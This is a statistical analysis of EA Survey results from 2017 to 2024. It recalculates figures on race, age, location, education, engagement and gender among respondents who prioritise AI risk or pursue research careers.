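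The next year Rethink Priorities switched its headline figure to the stricter definition, which counts only respondents who ticked "white" and nothing else. The report's summary therefore described the community as 76% white, based on 75.9% of the 2020 respondents, although around 83% had ticked "white" alone or with another option. The recalculated figure for 2020 is 81.5%, which matches neither percentage.

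The original and recalculated percentages of white respondents in 2020 probably differ because they use different denominators. The recalculated series has 1,278 white respondents out of 1,569. If the same 1,278 people were 75.9% of the original total, that total was about 1,684, or 115 more. The additional 115 could be people who saw the question but declined to state their race. The survey team has not confirmed this, but it fits the numbers better than the alternative, that the 1,278 includes everyone who ticked "white" in any combination. In that case, the original 83% would imply a total of about 1,540, which is smaller than the 1,569 in the later count.

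The change between 2019 and 2020 depends entirely on which pair of figures one uses:

| Way of counting | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline of each year's own report | 86.9% | 75.9% | −11 |
| Ticked "white", with or without another category | 86.9% | about 83% | about −4 |
| Recalculated series | 80.5% | 81.5% | +1 |

Under the consistent definition, the white share rose slightly over the twelve months, by an amount well within the range of chance. Comparing the two headlines would give the false impression that the community had become much more diverse.

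The published share of white respondents fell from 88.9% in 2017 to 78.3% in 2018. Rethink Priorities pointed out that no other group had grown noticeably, and that the drop came from the many people who had skipped the question or preferred not to answer. The 78.3% figure counted these people in the total. Among those who answered, the recalculated share is 83.4%. Rethink Charity's 2019 report swapped the figures for the two years, giving 89% for 2018 and 78% for 2017.

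Counting people who skip a question can change the percentages a lot. In the first version of the 2022 report, some charts showed percentages of all respondents and others showed percentages of those who had answered. As a result, the share who were atheist, agnostic or non-religious appeared as both 69.6% of all respondents and 79.8% of those who answered. Both figures were correct. After readers asked which was right, Sleegers and Moss changed all the charts to show percentages of those who answered.

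Even after recalculation, the figures are not fully comparable across years, because the race question changed. The 2017 form had four separate yes-or-no questions, about being white, black, Asian and Hispanic, and no "other" option. Another 554 people took a short version about donations that did not include race, and they may well have been involved for longer than average. The largest drop in the share of white respondents, from 88.5% to 83.4%, came between the 2017 survey and the next one, so at least part of it may be due to the new format.

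Starting the comparison in 2018 is safer. The white share of respondents fell by 8.4 percentage points between 2018 and 2024 (standard error 1.2), far more than chance would produce. The 3-point fall since 2022 is also statistically significant at the usual threshold. As with gender, a change in who answers the survey could explain either fall.

The 25% of respondents in 2024 who were "other than white" include the 4.9% of all respondents who identified with two or more groups. If everyone in that 4.9% ticked "white", only 20.1% of respondents did not identify as white at all. In 2019 the most common combination was white and Hispanic, and it is unclear how many of those people would call themselves non-white or people of colour. The categories follow CEA's, which derive from the American and British censuses and fit some countries better than others. Sharing categories makes the survey easier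 to compare with CEA's data, but only if both sources treat multiple answers the same way.

### Why respondents are getting older

Respondents are skewed more by age than by gender or race. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that about 80% of respondents were under 35, and that the sample had fewer people over 34 than women or non-white people. The median age has since risen from 27 to 31.

The average age of respondents rose by five years between 2014 and 2024. It would have risen by ten if the same people had answered every survey, but younger people kept joining. The average can rise because existing members grow older, newcomers are older than they used to be, or fewer students join. Rethink Priorities favoured the first explanation in 2018.

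Respondents' average age is the sum of their average age when they first got involved and the average number of years since then. Rethink Charity reported both parts for 2019. For 2024, subtracting the average age at first involvement from the average age gives the average number of years since.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at first involvement | 27 | 26.7 |
| Average years since then | 3.8 | 5.7 |
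| Average age | 30.7 | 32.4 |

(The first column does not add up exactly because of rounding.) The whole increase since 2019 comes from the second row. Respondents in 2024 had been involved for about two years longer on average and had started at almost the same age. This supports the view that members are ageing, but average involvement would also rise if fewer newcomers had joined, or if the survey had become better at reaching long-standing members than new ones. A large share of respondents in 2024 came through direct email. If many of those emails went to people who had answered before, there is reason to suspect the last explanation, which would mean that the sample aged faster than the community.

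There is also some evidence that newer recruits were older when they joined. In the 2024 survey, people in the earliest cohorts had first got involved at about 25 on average, and people in recent cohorts at about 28. After finding a similar pattern in 2020, Rethink Priorities suggested that older people might feel more at home as the community aged. Or members might be recruiting their friends and colleagues, who were also getting older.

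But this is another comparison between cohorts, and dropout could produce the difference here too. Rethink Priorities noted that the least engaged respondents were considerably older than the rest, and speculated that people who join late in life might be more likely to leave. The earlier cohorts would then consist mainly of people who joined young.

In the 2019 survey, people who had joined that year had an average age of 30. If the 2019 cohort fits the pattern in the 2024 survey, the members who still answered in 2024 had joined at an average age of 28 or younger, so some of the older recruits must have left or stopped answering. This comparison is crude because the median age of the 2019 joiners was only 25, which means that a few much older people had pulled up the average. The average age at first involvement across the whole sample also suggests that older recruits dropped out. It was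 28 in 2018, 27 in 2019, 26 in 2020, 26.5 in 2022 and 26.7 in 2024, but it should have risen if recruits had been getting steadily older and staying as long as everyone else. Dropout among older recruits therefore looks like a substantial part of the explanation, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence that women leave faster.

Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, while the share in full-time work rose from 48.6% to 56.7%. If undergraduates are 21 on average, everyone else must have averaged 31.5 in 2020 to produce that year's mean age of 29.7. Lowering the undergraduate share to 9.4% while keeping both averages the same raises the mean to 30.5. The decline in undergraduates would thus account for about 0.9 years of the 2.8-year rise in average age between 2020 and 2024.

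The fall in the share of students overlaps with the ageing of members, since a student who graduates and takes a job changes both figures. The share of students also depends on whether new students replace the graduates. Among people who had joined in the year before the 2022 survey, 41% were students, so universities were still an important source of recruits. The drop by 2024 could mean that university groups were attracting fewer people, or that the survey reached fewer of the people they attracted.

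The average age also fell by a year between 2019 and 2020, which ageing cannot explain. Either more young people had joined or fewer older ones had answered, and similar changes could also raise the average by a year. The true average for the community could be above or below 32.4, because emails to past respondents probably make the sample too old, but the survey also misses most of the people with little involvement, who tend to be older.

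## Where respondents live and where they studied

In the 2024 EA Survey, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom. Another 32% lived elsewhere in Europe, most commonly in Germany (7.0%) and the Netherlands (5.8%), and 20% lived in the rest of the world. Canada and Australia accounted for more than 40% of that last group. About 7% of the sample, or some 145 people, lived in low- and middle-income countries, about half of them in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

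### The American and British share

| Survey year | USA | UK | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 36.3% | 16.2% | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 39% | 16% | 55% |
| 2020 | 39% | 14% | 53% |
| 2022 | 35% | 14% | 49% |
| 2024 | 34.4% | 13.5% | 47.9% |

The 2018 figures, from *EA Survey 2018 Series*, are probably too low to compare with the rest, because they seem to be shares of the whole sample, including people who skipped the question. The published shares of the five largest countries add up to 72% at most, and Rethink Charity later reported that 22% lived elsewhere. That leaves at least 6% who apparently gave no country. Without them, the American and British share in 2018 is about 56%, and the rise in 2019 disappears.

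The combined share therefore fell by about seven points between 2018 and 2022. It has fallen by only one more point since then, less than the standard error of the difference (about 1.4 points). The survey team thinks the decline may have slowed or stopped. But many more respondents came through the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2024 than in 2022, and if its readers are mostly American, they could have hidden a continuing decline among everyone else.

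Newer cohorts are also more international. In the 2020 survey, people living in the US or UK made up 85% to 91% of the earliest cohorts but no more than half of those who had joined since 2017. The survey team found that the US and UK share of a given cohort stayed about the same from one survey to the next, which suggests that recruitment has spread to more countries. That share would have risen if people in other countries had dropped out faster or had moved to the US or UK after joining.

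### What residence leaves out

Until 2020 the survey asked only where respondents lived at the time. One reader of the 2018 results asked for questions about citizenship and the city where people had first got involved. The reader mentioned a running joke about a brain drain from Australia to the US and UK, especially for jobs in the movement. If someone joined a group in Melbourne and then moved to Oxford for work, the survey counted them under the UK, and the results did not show that the Melbourne group had recruited them.

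The survey team has since added a question on country of origin. The 2022 report already compared origin with residence, although the 2024 report presents the comparison as new. In 2024, 34.1% of respondents living in the UK and 12.4% of those in the US came from another country. The share was about a third in Canada, New Zealand and the Netherlands, and 62% in Switzerland, where most of the respondents from abroad came from Germany. Almost all respondents living in Poland were from there.

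People who had moved to the UK made up about 4.6% of all respondents (34.1% of the 13.5% who lived there), and people who had moved to the US about 4.3%. At least as many respondents had moved to the UK as to the US, although the American community is two and a half times as large. In total, 48% of respondents lived in the US or the UK, but only about 39% were Americans living in the US or Britons living in the UK.

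The loss is clearest for India. In 2022, 1.8% of respondents gave it as their country of origin, but less than half that share lived there, and the largest group of emigrants had gone to the US. Someone who used residence to judge where the movement's talented people come from would underestimate India's share by more than half.

Country of origin does not show when or why people moved. They may have left as children, gone abroad to study, or taken a job at an EA organisation. At least a third of respondents in Switzerland are students, so many of the Germans there may have come for university. The survey reports do not show where people lived when they first got involved in EA.

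### Cities and AI safety jobs

London had the largest share of respondents in 2024 (6.7%), followed by the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%), Washington DC (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). These four places account for less than a fifth of the sample, and most respondents live outside the major hubs. In 2019, according to Rethink Charity, 40% lived in cities with fewer than ten respondents. Few smaller places are suburbs of bigger hubs. The survey team checked 476 of them in the 2018 data and found only 45 within about 50 kilometres of another city on the list.

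The Bay Area was the largest hub until London overtook it in 2022. The Bay Area's published share was 9% in both 2018 and 2019, but the 2019 figure excludes the quarter of respondents who didn't name a city. As a percentage of all respondents, its share fell from 9.0% to 6.4%.

AI safety work is much more geographically concentrated than survey respondents are. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. An older count in *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF* found that 61 of the 112 AI safety and policy vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board were in San Francisco and 16 were in London. These two places had 69% of the vacancies but are home to about 12% of survey respondents, though vacancies are only a rough guide to where people already work.

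One could try to correct for this by weighting respondents so that their locations match the jobs. Each of the roughly 118 people in the Bay Area would then count 9.6 times, each Londoner 2.1 times and everyone else 0.36 times. Such uneven weights make the results less precise. The effective sample size, meaning the size of a random sample with the same precision, is

n / (t₁²/s₁ + t₂²/s₂ + t₃²/s₃)

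where n is the number of respondents, t is each location's share of the jobs and s is its share of the sample. For the Bay Area, London and everywhere else, this gives

2,078 / (0.545²/0.057 + 0.143²/0.067 + 0.313²/0.876) ≈ 370

The margin of error on the share of women would grow from about 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points, and the weights would correct only for where respondents live, not for what work they do.

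Where the workforce lives matters because respondents differ between cities. In 2020, the Bay Area and London had above-average shares of men. Only 5% to 8% of respondents in the Bay Area, Boston and New York were the first generation of their family to go to university, compared with 17% of the whole sample. Engagement varies even more. In 2024, 72% of respondents in Oxford and about half of those in London and Washington put themselves at the highest of five engagement levels. National or global averages could therefore be quite misleading about the people in the cities where AI safety organisations hire.

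### Countries with few respondents

Most national samples are too small for detailed comparisons. The survey team reports results for countries with as few as 25 respondents. In a sample that small, an estimate that 30% of respondents are women has a margin of error of 18 percentage points. Rankings by respondents per capita are also unstable. Some small countries have gone from the top ten in one edition to no respondents in another, and New Zealand's count doubled between 2018 and 2019 while the whole sample shrank.

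Comparing respondents' race with national populations is also difficult because many countries publish no figures that match the survey's American and British categories. Where such figures exist, they are an imperfect benchmark because respondents are mostly young and highly educated. The survey team noted after the 2020 survey that US respondents were more likely to be white than the American population, while UK respondents were less likely to be white than the British population.

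The outlets that carry the survey link are mainly in English, which probably helps explain why few respondents come from much of Asia, Africa and Latin America. For AI safety, the most serious gap is China. *AI safety*, a page of research statistics from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that 21% of English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation, 12% at a Chinese one and 5% at a German one. In the 2024 EA Survey, China, India, Brazil and the Philippines together accounted for only about 3.5% of respondents.

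These article counts cover a much wider field than the AI safety workforce. The percentages imply about 56,000 articles in total, many presumably by people outside that workforce. But even if only a small part of the Chinese research is relevant, the survey would miss nearly all the people who do that part.

### Degrees, subjects and student status

Respondents are highly educated, but the latest published figures on their degrees are from 2019. In 2018, Rethink Priorities found that 38% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 27% a master's and 13% a doctorate. In 2019, Rethink Charity reported 42%, 30% and 16%. The 2019 figures include degrees still in progress, so the increase does not show that the community had become better educated. Rethink Priorities dropped the question in 2020 to make room for other questions.

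The figures understate the education respondents will eventually have, because many were still young. Among those over 25 in 2019, around half or more had completed a master's or doctorate. Men were more likely than women to have a doctorate (16.5% compared with 12.4%), and women were more likely to have a master's (33.5% compared with 29.4%).

Most respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects in both 2018 and 2019. Philosophy was third in 2018, one response ahead of economics, and fifth in 2019. Respondents could choose several subjects, so someone with a joint degree in mathematics and philosophy counts towards both.

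In 2024, 23.3% of respondents were students, including some who also had jobs. The share has fallen most in continental Europe:

| Students among respondents | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| USA | 22.4% | 15.5% |
| UK | 25.4% | 23.4% |
| Rest of Europe | 42.0% | 28.2% |

The rest of Europe makes up about a third of the sample, so its decline lowered the overall share of students by more than four points. The American decline lowered it by a little over two. If European university groups had weakened, that would explain the difference, but so would less effort by those groups to get their members to answer the survey.

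### How many went to a top university?

In the 2024 report, almost 30% of respondents who had attended a university named one ranked in the world's top 25. *EA Survey 2022* gives 18.4%. The two percentages probably have different denominators, so the difference may not mean that the community became much more elite in two years.

The 2024 figure is a share of the 1,652 people who named at least one university, not of all 2,078 respondents. The 2022 report refers simply to "respondents" and does not say how many of them named a university. If its figure is a share of everyone in the sample, the equivalent of the 2024 figure depends on how many answered the question:

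| Share of 2022 respondents who named a university | Share of those at a top-25 university |
|---|---|
| 62%, as in 2019 | 29.7% |
| 79.5%, as in 2024 | 23.1% |
| 18.4% already excludes people who named none | 18.4% |

Depending on the row, the share of respondents from top universities either stayed the same or rose by about 7 or 11 points.

Another figure in the 2022 report must be wrong. The report puts 38% of respondents at universities in the top 100 and 61.3% at universities outside the top 250, which leaves less than 1% for the 150 universities in between. The 61.3% may be the share outside the top 100 or the share inside the top 250. The second reading would fit the 2024 results, in which almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one in the top 200. If that reading is correct, the middle row of the table is the most plausible, and part of the rise since 2022 is real.

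A real rise could occur even if the movement were not recruiting more from elite universities. Respondents could list up to five universities in 2024 and named 1.57 on average, so studying for a master's or doctorate gives them another chance to attend a highly ranked one. A sample with fewer undergraduates will therefore tend to produce a higher figure. Rankings also change from year to year, and a single popular university entering the top 25 would raise the figure.

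The 2019 survey avoided the problem of later degrees by asking only about undergraduate study. Of the 1,556 people who gave a valid answer, 310 (20%) had attended a top-20 university. This figure cannot be compared directly with either later one. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey covered people closer to AI safety work, whom the grantmaker had selected because they were doing or considering longtermist work, including work on AI risk. Of its respondents, 44% had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% of EA Survey respondents using the same list. Including postgraduate study raised the Open Philanthropy figure to 61%.

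In the same group, 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, more than twice the share in the 2019 EA Survey. In both surveys, about two thirds had studied science or technology. Open Philanthropy chose people partly from those it already knew, which may have favoured graduates of a few famous universities. But a gap this large suggests that the EA Survey understates how many people in longtermist careers have elite degrees.

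## Respondents who prioritise AI risk or pursue research

In the 2024 EA Survey, 35% of the people who rated AI risk called it the top priority, and about 70% called it either the top priority or a near-top priority. Global health and poverty came second, with 30% calling it the top priority. Between 1,795 and 1,877 people rated each cause, so the sample contains roughly 640 people who put AI risk first.

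The group has grown quickly. In *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences*, McCormick (2017) counted 237 respondents who prioritised AI risk, about 16% of those who answered, while 41% put global poverty first. *EA Survey 2018 Series* reported that the share had risen to 19.3% in the next edition. About 16% of respondents in the first two editions wanted the movement to spend nothing on AI risk, but only about 6% did in 2017. In 2019, however, climate change drew more top ratings than AI risk.

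Some of the growth came from people changing their minds. In *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of those who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Most of those who switched had moved away from global poverty, and most had moved towards reducing catastrophic risks.

The sample also became more engaged, which would raise support for prioritising AI risk even if nobody changed their mind. Highly engaged respondents made up 44% of the sample in 2019 and 55% in 2022, and the 2024 career figures imply that their share was still about 55%. But this can explain only a small part of the growth. If AI prioritisers were 30 percentage points more common among highly engaged respondents than among the rest, an 11-point shift would add 0.11 × 30 = 3.3 points to the share of AI prioritisers, which has actually risen by almost 16 points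 since 2018. Elsey and Moss's report on the 2022 edition, *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (2024), also found that ratings of AI risk had risen among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents.

### Which breakdowns exist

It is easy to confuse the share of women who are AI prioritisers with the share of AI prioritisers who are women. The first is a rate within a group, and the second describes who the AI prioritisers are. Nearly everything the survey team has published is about rates or average ratings:

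| Characteristic | Published results on AI risk or longtermist causes |
|---|---|
| Gender | Shares giving AI risk the top rating (2018), differences in average ratings (2019, 2020), regressions |
| Age | Regressions |
| Race | Regressions |
| Country | Shares giving AI risk the top rating (2018), average ratings (2019, 2024) |
| Engagement | Average ratings (2019 to 2024), regressions |

A regression estimates how ratings differ with one characteristic, such as gender, among people who are alike on the other characteristics in the model. The published reports do not give AI prioritisers' average age, racial make-up or universities. Since 2018 they have also not given the percentages of men and women who chose the top rating.

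The survey team's reply to a reader of McCormick is a rare exception. The San Francisco Bay Area was home to 3.7% of respondents in 2017 but 9.6% of AI prioritisers, or about 23 of the 237. Bay Area residents were heavily overrepresented among AI prioritisers, though about nine in ten AI prioritisers lived elsewhere.

### Men and women in 2018

The 2018 results can be used to calculate the gender balance of respondents who prioritised AI risk, because they include the rate for each gender and the number of men and women in the sample. Rethink Priorities reported that AI risk was the top priority for 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women, in a sample of 1,799 men and 789 women. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, at 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women.

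| | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,799 | 789 | 70% |
| Rated AI risk the top priority | 22.6% | 9.3% | – |
| Estimated AI prioritisers | 407 | 73 | 85% |

The last figure is 407 / (407 + 73) = 0.848. Men outnumbered women by 2.3 to 1 in the whole sample and by about 5.5 to 1 among AI prioritisers. The latter group has only 480 people, so random sampling error alone would be about three percentage points either way.

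The calculation leaves out the 63 respondents of other genders because the report gives no rate for them. If they had chosen AI risk as often as men did, they would add 14 people to the group that chose it and lower the share of men in that group to 82%. Men make up 68% of the whole sample when respondents of other genders are counted, so the gap between the two shares would hardly change.

It also ignores missing ratings. Of the 2,601 people in the original analysis, 146 rated no cause at all. If all 146 were men, the share of men among AI prioritisers would be 84%, and if all were women, it would be 87%. The true figure could fall slightly outside this range, since some people rated other causes but skipped AI risk.

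The form asked for one top priority, but 403 people named more than one. A woman who chose both climate change and AI risk, for example, counts as prioritising both. The survey team's technical appendix, *Analysis Details*, reports that excluding these people changed the estimated effect of gender by less than 1%.

Donations reported in the previous survey, in 2017, follow the same pattern. McCormick found that 10.9% of male donors but only 1.6% of female donors had given to organisations working on the far future, while men and women were about equally likely to have donated to poverty charities. The percentages are rough because the form listed only two far-future organisations, but the difference is too large to be explained by how people use a rating scale.

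### The gender gap after 2018

Men still gave AI risk higher average ratings than women in 2019. When respondents had to pick a single broad cause, men leaned towards the long-term future, while the largest group of women chose global poverty.

The regressions in *EA Survey 2019 Series* found larger associations with the communities people belonged to and how they had got involved in effective altruism. Members of LessWrong had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI risk the top rating, and people who had got involved through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of rating it more highly. If 20% of non-members gave AI risk the top rating, for example, 2.5 times the odds would mean that about 38% of members did. The report lists only associations with odds ratios of about two or more, and being a man is on the list for climate change but not for AI risk.

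This does not show that the gender gap had closed, because some of the characteristics in the model overlap. In the 2018 data, LessWrong membership and being a woman lay at opposite ends of one of the two main dimensions along which respondents differed. If many men learned about AI risk on LessWrong, part of the difference between men and women will appear in the regression as an effect of LessWrong membership. Such a regression is more useful for finding out why people prioritise AI risk than for finding out who they are.

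In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 men and 400 women, 60% of the men and 40% of the women are highly engaged. Among both men and women, 45% of highly engaged people and 20% of the rest prioritise AI risk. A regression that accounts for engagement would correctly find no effect of gender. But 350 men and 120 women prioritise AI risk, so men make up 74% of that group and 71% of the sample. Estimating the gender balance of actual respondents who prioritise AI risk requires the raw percentages, which the survey team last published for 2018.

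In 2020, Rethink Priorities compared how men and other respondents rated groups of causes. It formed the groups using factor analysis, which finds sets of questions with correlated answers, and averaged each person's ratings within each group. Among more engaged respondents, men and others rated longtermist causes similarly. Respondents who were not men rated neartermist causes higher than men did at every level of engagement.

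Elsey and Moss seem to contradict this. In the 2022 data, being a man predicted favouring longtermist over neartermist causes, even after accounting for engagement, age, race, student status, US residence and the year people got involved. The outcome in that analysis was a difference score. It subtracts the average rating of two neartermist causes from the average rating of four longtermist ones, so it can change when either average changes. Two invented respondents show how:

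| Rating from 1 to 5 | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 5 | 5 |
| Biosecurity | 4 | 4 |
| Nuclear security | 3 | 3 |
| Other existential risks | 4 | 4 |
| **Longtermist average** | **4** | **4** |
| Global health and poverty | 4 | 5 |
| Mental health | 2 | 3 |
| **Neartermist average** | **3** | **4** |
| **Difference score** | **1** | **0** |

Both prioritise AI risk, and they agree completely about catastrophic risks. The man has the higher difference score only because he gives lower ratings to global health and mental health. Elsey and Moss found that men rated both causes lower, so the 2022 result is compatible with men and women having similar views on AI risk.

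The level of the score is also somewhat arbitrary. In *EA Survey 2022 Geography*, Elsey and Moss warn that low ratings for mental health pull the neartermist average down a lot. Without mental health, the man in the example would score 0 and the woman −1. A positive score does not mean that someone prefers longtermist causes in absolute terms, but comparisons between groups can still be informative.

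Neither edition is conclusive about the gender gap for AI risk alone. Two of the four causes in the 2022 longtermist average are biosecurity and nuclear security, and the gap may be different for them. One reader of the 2022 results asked what would happen if AI were separated from the other three causes. The gap might be larger for AI alone, because men were more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most, that low-probability, high-impact projects are worth supporting and that most of the future's value lies in digital minds. Agreement with these ideas was associated with higher ratings for AI risk, but much less with ratings for biosecurity or nuclear security.

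Even if men and women gave AI risk the same average rating, the group with more divided opinions could contain more AI prioritisers.

The 2024 regressions predicted ratings of each cause separately, which avoids the problem with difference scores. Engagement was the strongest predictor. The clearest gender differences were for climate change and mental health, which women and non-binary respondents rated higher than men did. In a separate question about dividing the movement's resources, men gave slightly more to longtermist causes. The survey team did not highlight gender as a predictor of ratings for AI risk.

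The gender balance of AI prioritisers in 2024 therefore depends on how much more likely men were than women to give AI risk the top rating, which nobody outside the survey team knows. The sample had 1,318 men and 504 women.

| Men's rate divided by women's rate | Share of men among AI prioritisers in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no difference) | 72% |
| 1.25 | 77% |
| 1.5 | 80% |
| 2.0 | 84% |
| 2.43 (as in 2018) | 86% |

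Later evidence suggests that the ratio has fallen since 2018, so the top of this range looks less likely than the middle. But this evidence is weak because none of the later analyses measured the ratio directly. The 85% figure is from 2018, when the group was much smaller, and is not a reliable description of AI prioritisers today.

### Age and race

In 2018, younger respondents were more likely to choose AI risk as their top priority, and older respondents were more likely to choose climate change. The 2022 results were similar. Age, unlike gender, was related to both halves of the difference score, since older respondents rated longtermist causes lower and neartermist causes higher. Respondents who prioritised AI risk were therefore probably somewhat younger than the average respondent in those years, but how much younger is unknown.

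The evidence on race is weaker. *Analysis Details* describes race and education as "not powerful additions" to the early 2018 models. In 2022, white respondents had slightly higher difference scores, but they also gave neartermist causes slightly lower ratings, which may account for much of the result. A reader suggested that people who are further removed from suffering find it easier to focus on the future. That would fit the findings on both race and gender, but the survey didn't measure distance from suffering, so its data can't be used to test the idea.

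The 2024 survey showed no clear association between prioritising AI risk and either age or race, but such associations may still exist. The survey team had stopped using the difference score in its analysis of causes, the sample was smaller, and a weak association is easy to miss. Nothing in the three editions suggests that the racial composition of AI prioritisers differs from that of other respondents by more than a few percentage points.

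### Engagement

The difference by engagement is larger and more consistent. In 2022, highly engaged respondents rated AI risk above every other cause, while less engaged ones gave global poverty a higher rating. Elsey and Moss also looked at which kind of cause received each person's highest rating:

| Highest rating went to | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes but no neartermist cause | 47% | 26% |
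| Neartermist causes but no longtermist cause | 13% | 31% |

Of the respondents who gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, 69% were highly engaged. Highly engaged people made up 55% of the sample, and 47% of them rated causes this way, compared with 26% of less engaged people. The two groups therefore contributed 25.9 points (0.55 × 47) and 11.7 points (0.45 × 26), which add up to the published total of 37.6%. People who prioritise AI risk are probably similarly engaged, although some of these longtermist respondents will have put biosecurity or another risk first.

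Highly engaged respondents may be more longtermist because people come to care about AI risk as they learn more about effective altruism, or because people who disagree with the movement's focus on AI lose interest and leave. In the 2019 survey, different views about causes were the second most common reason people gave for becoming less interested in effective altruism. The survey team found that highly engaged respondents were more longtermist even among people who had joined in the same year, so time in the movement does not fully explain the pattern. Dropout could still contribute, since people who joined in the same year can leave for different reasons.

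The engagement scale may also contribute to the difference. In the version described in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, examples of level 4 include attending an EA Global conference and applying for career coaching, while examples of level 5 include leading a local group and working at an organisation aligned with effective altruism. A donor who has given a tenth of her income to malaria charities for ten years might choose 3, while someone who has just taken a job at an AI safety organisation with links to the movement could choose 5 because of that job. If AI safety has more such jobs than global health, the scale will partly measure whether people work on AI.

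A reader of the 2022 results similarly objected that people who favour global health count as less engaged even when they are just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement differs from commitment but replied that other measures showed the same pattern. For example, people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge favoured longtermist causes more than those who had not. The pledge has no obvious connection to AI jobs, so this suggests that the design of the scale is not the whole explanation.

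### How much the models explain

Rethink Priorities' 2018 models explained at most 17% of the variation in people's preferred causes, and the 2019 models explained between 2% and 15%. Most of the differences in opinion were therefore not explained by the factors in the models, which included people's gender, the groups they belonged to and how they had got involved.

Low explained variation is compatible with a very lopsided group. In the 2018 calculation, AI prioritisers were 85% men. But if one tries to predict whether someone is an AI prioritiser from gender alone, the share of variation explained is

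(0.695 × 0.305 × 0.133²) / (0.185 × 0.815) ≈ 2.5%

Here 0.695 and 0.305 are the shares of men and women, 0.133 is the difference between the rates at which they put AI risk first, and 0.185 is the overall rate. The figure is so low because most men, like most women, did not put AI risk first (77% of men did not).

The low figures are a good reason not to guess an individual's opinions from demographics. They also make it harder to explain why the groups differ, because something the survey did not ask about could easily cause the associations. They do not affect the gender balance calculation, which uses only the counts and the rates.

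### Country of residence

British respondents used to be less likely to prioritise AI risk than those in other large communities. In 2018, 14.0% of respondents in the UK put it first, compared with 20.3% in the US and 21.6% in Germany. Giving What We Can may partly explain the difference, since almost half of the UK respondents had taken its pledge and people who had got involved through the organisation were less likely to choose AI risk.

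The British and American positions have since reversed, although the later figures use different measures. The UK had a higher difference score than the US in 2022 and again in 2024, when the gap was about 0.18 points. Scores within each country had a standard deviation of about 1, so a randomly chosen UK respondent would have a higher score than a randomly chosen US respondent only about 55% of the time. Respondents in the UK and the rest of Europe also gave AI risk higher average ratings in 2024 than those in the US or elsewhere.

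Greater engagement may explain the higher British ratings. In 2024, 41% of UK respondents put themselves at the highest level of engagement, compared with 24% in the US. A regression could separate the effects of engagement and country. The survey team's first 2024 models included US residence and showed that it was associated with ratings of AI risk, climate change, mental health and other existential risks. The team removed US residence from the published models because it had concluded that the result was misleading.

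The comparison was flawed because it grouped all countries other than the US together. To check the result, the team fitted a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees and can treat each country separately. They then looked at how the predicted ratings changed when only the country changed. The effects varied a lot between countries, and the US was close to most other countries. The apparent American effect probably came from a few outlying countries, such as India and the Philippines.

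Suppose that 700 US respondents rate AI risk 4 on average, as do 1,000 respondents in other countries, while another 100 people in two unusual countries rate it 3 on average. The average outside the US is then 3.9, and a regression would show that Americans rate AI risk higher, even though their average matches that of more than 90% of respondents elsewhere. The difference comes entirely from the 100 people in the two unusual countries.

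This is consistent with the higher average ratings in the UK and Europe. Those averages compare particular regions without accounting for engagement, whereas the regression controlled for engagement and compared the US with the rest of the world. The random forest also predicted ratings no better than the simpler models, so knowing someone's exact country adds little to the prediction.

Differences between cities may matter more. In 2017, 63% of Bay Area respondents considered AI risk a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% of other respondents. In 2019, Rethink Priorities found that AI risk and global poverty were the two highest-rated causes in the Bay Area, while global poverty and climate change were rated highest in New York and Boston.

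### From opinions to careers

Most respondents who prioritise AI risk presumably don't work on it. The question about career strategy is a better guide to what people do. In 2024, research was the most common answer, chosen by 18.5% of respondents. It was the main strategy of 20.2% of men and 14% of women, or about 266 men and 71 women. Men therefore make up about 79% of this group, compared with 72% of the sample. Both percentages leave out other genders, as in the 2018 calculation.

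The same calculation for other strategies gives very different results:

| Main career strategy in 2024 | Men | Women | Share of men in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning to give | 17.2% | 9.9% | 82% |
| Research | 20.2% | 14.0% | 79% |
| Organisation-building skills | 7.8% | 13.0% | 61% |
| Community building | 5.0% | 8.5% | 61% |
| Communication | 4.1% | 7.5% | 59% |

Men were also significantly more likely to choose research in *EA Survey 2022*, and significantly less likely to choose organisation-building. The AI safety workforce includes managers, operations staff and communications specialists as well as researchers, so if the field resembles the community in this respect, men will make up a larger share of its researchers than of its whole workforce. Women were also somewhat more likely than men to choose government and policy in 2024, but that difference could be due to chance.

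White and non-white respondents were about equally likely to choose research in both editions. The gap by engagement was larger, with 22.1% of highly engaged respondents and 14% of the rest naming research as their main strategy in 2024.

Respondents may name a strategy they only plan to follow, so a student who hopes to become a researcher may give the same answer as a professor. A new question in 2024 asked about people's main approach to doing good, and 28.7% answered that they worked full time on an impactful cause. The survey team found no notable gender difference on this answer, which suggests that this group, like the sample, is roughly 72% men. More than 80% of this group were highly engaged.

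Neither question is about which cause people work on, so "research" includes work on malaria and animal welfare as well as AI. The published results do not break down cause ratings by career strategy, so they do not show how many of the 337 men and women pursuing research prioritise AI risk.

If 35% of respondents prioritise AI risk and 18.5% pursue research, anywhere from 0 to 337 of the 1,822 men and women could do both. Multiplying the two percentages gives 6.5%, or about 118 people, but this estimate is correct only if those who prioritise AI risk pursue research at the same rate as other respondents.

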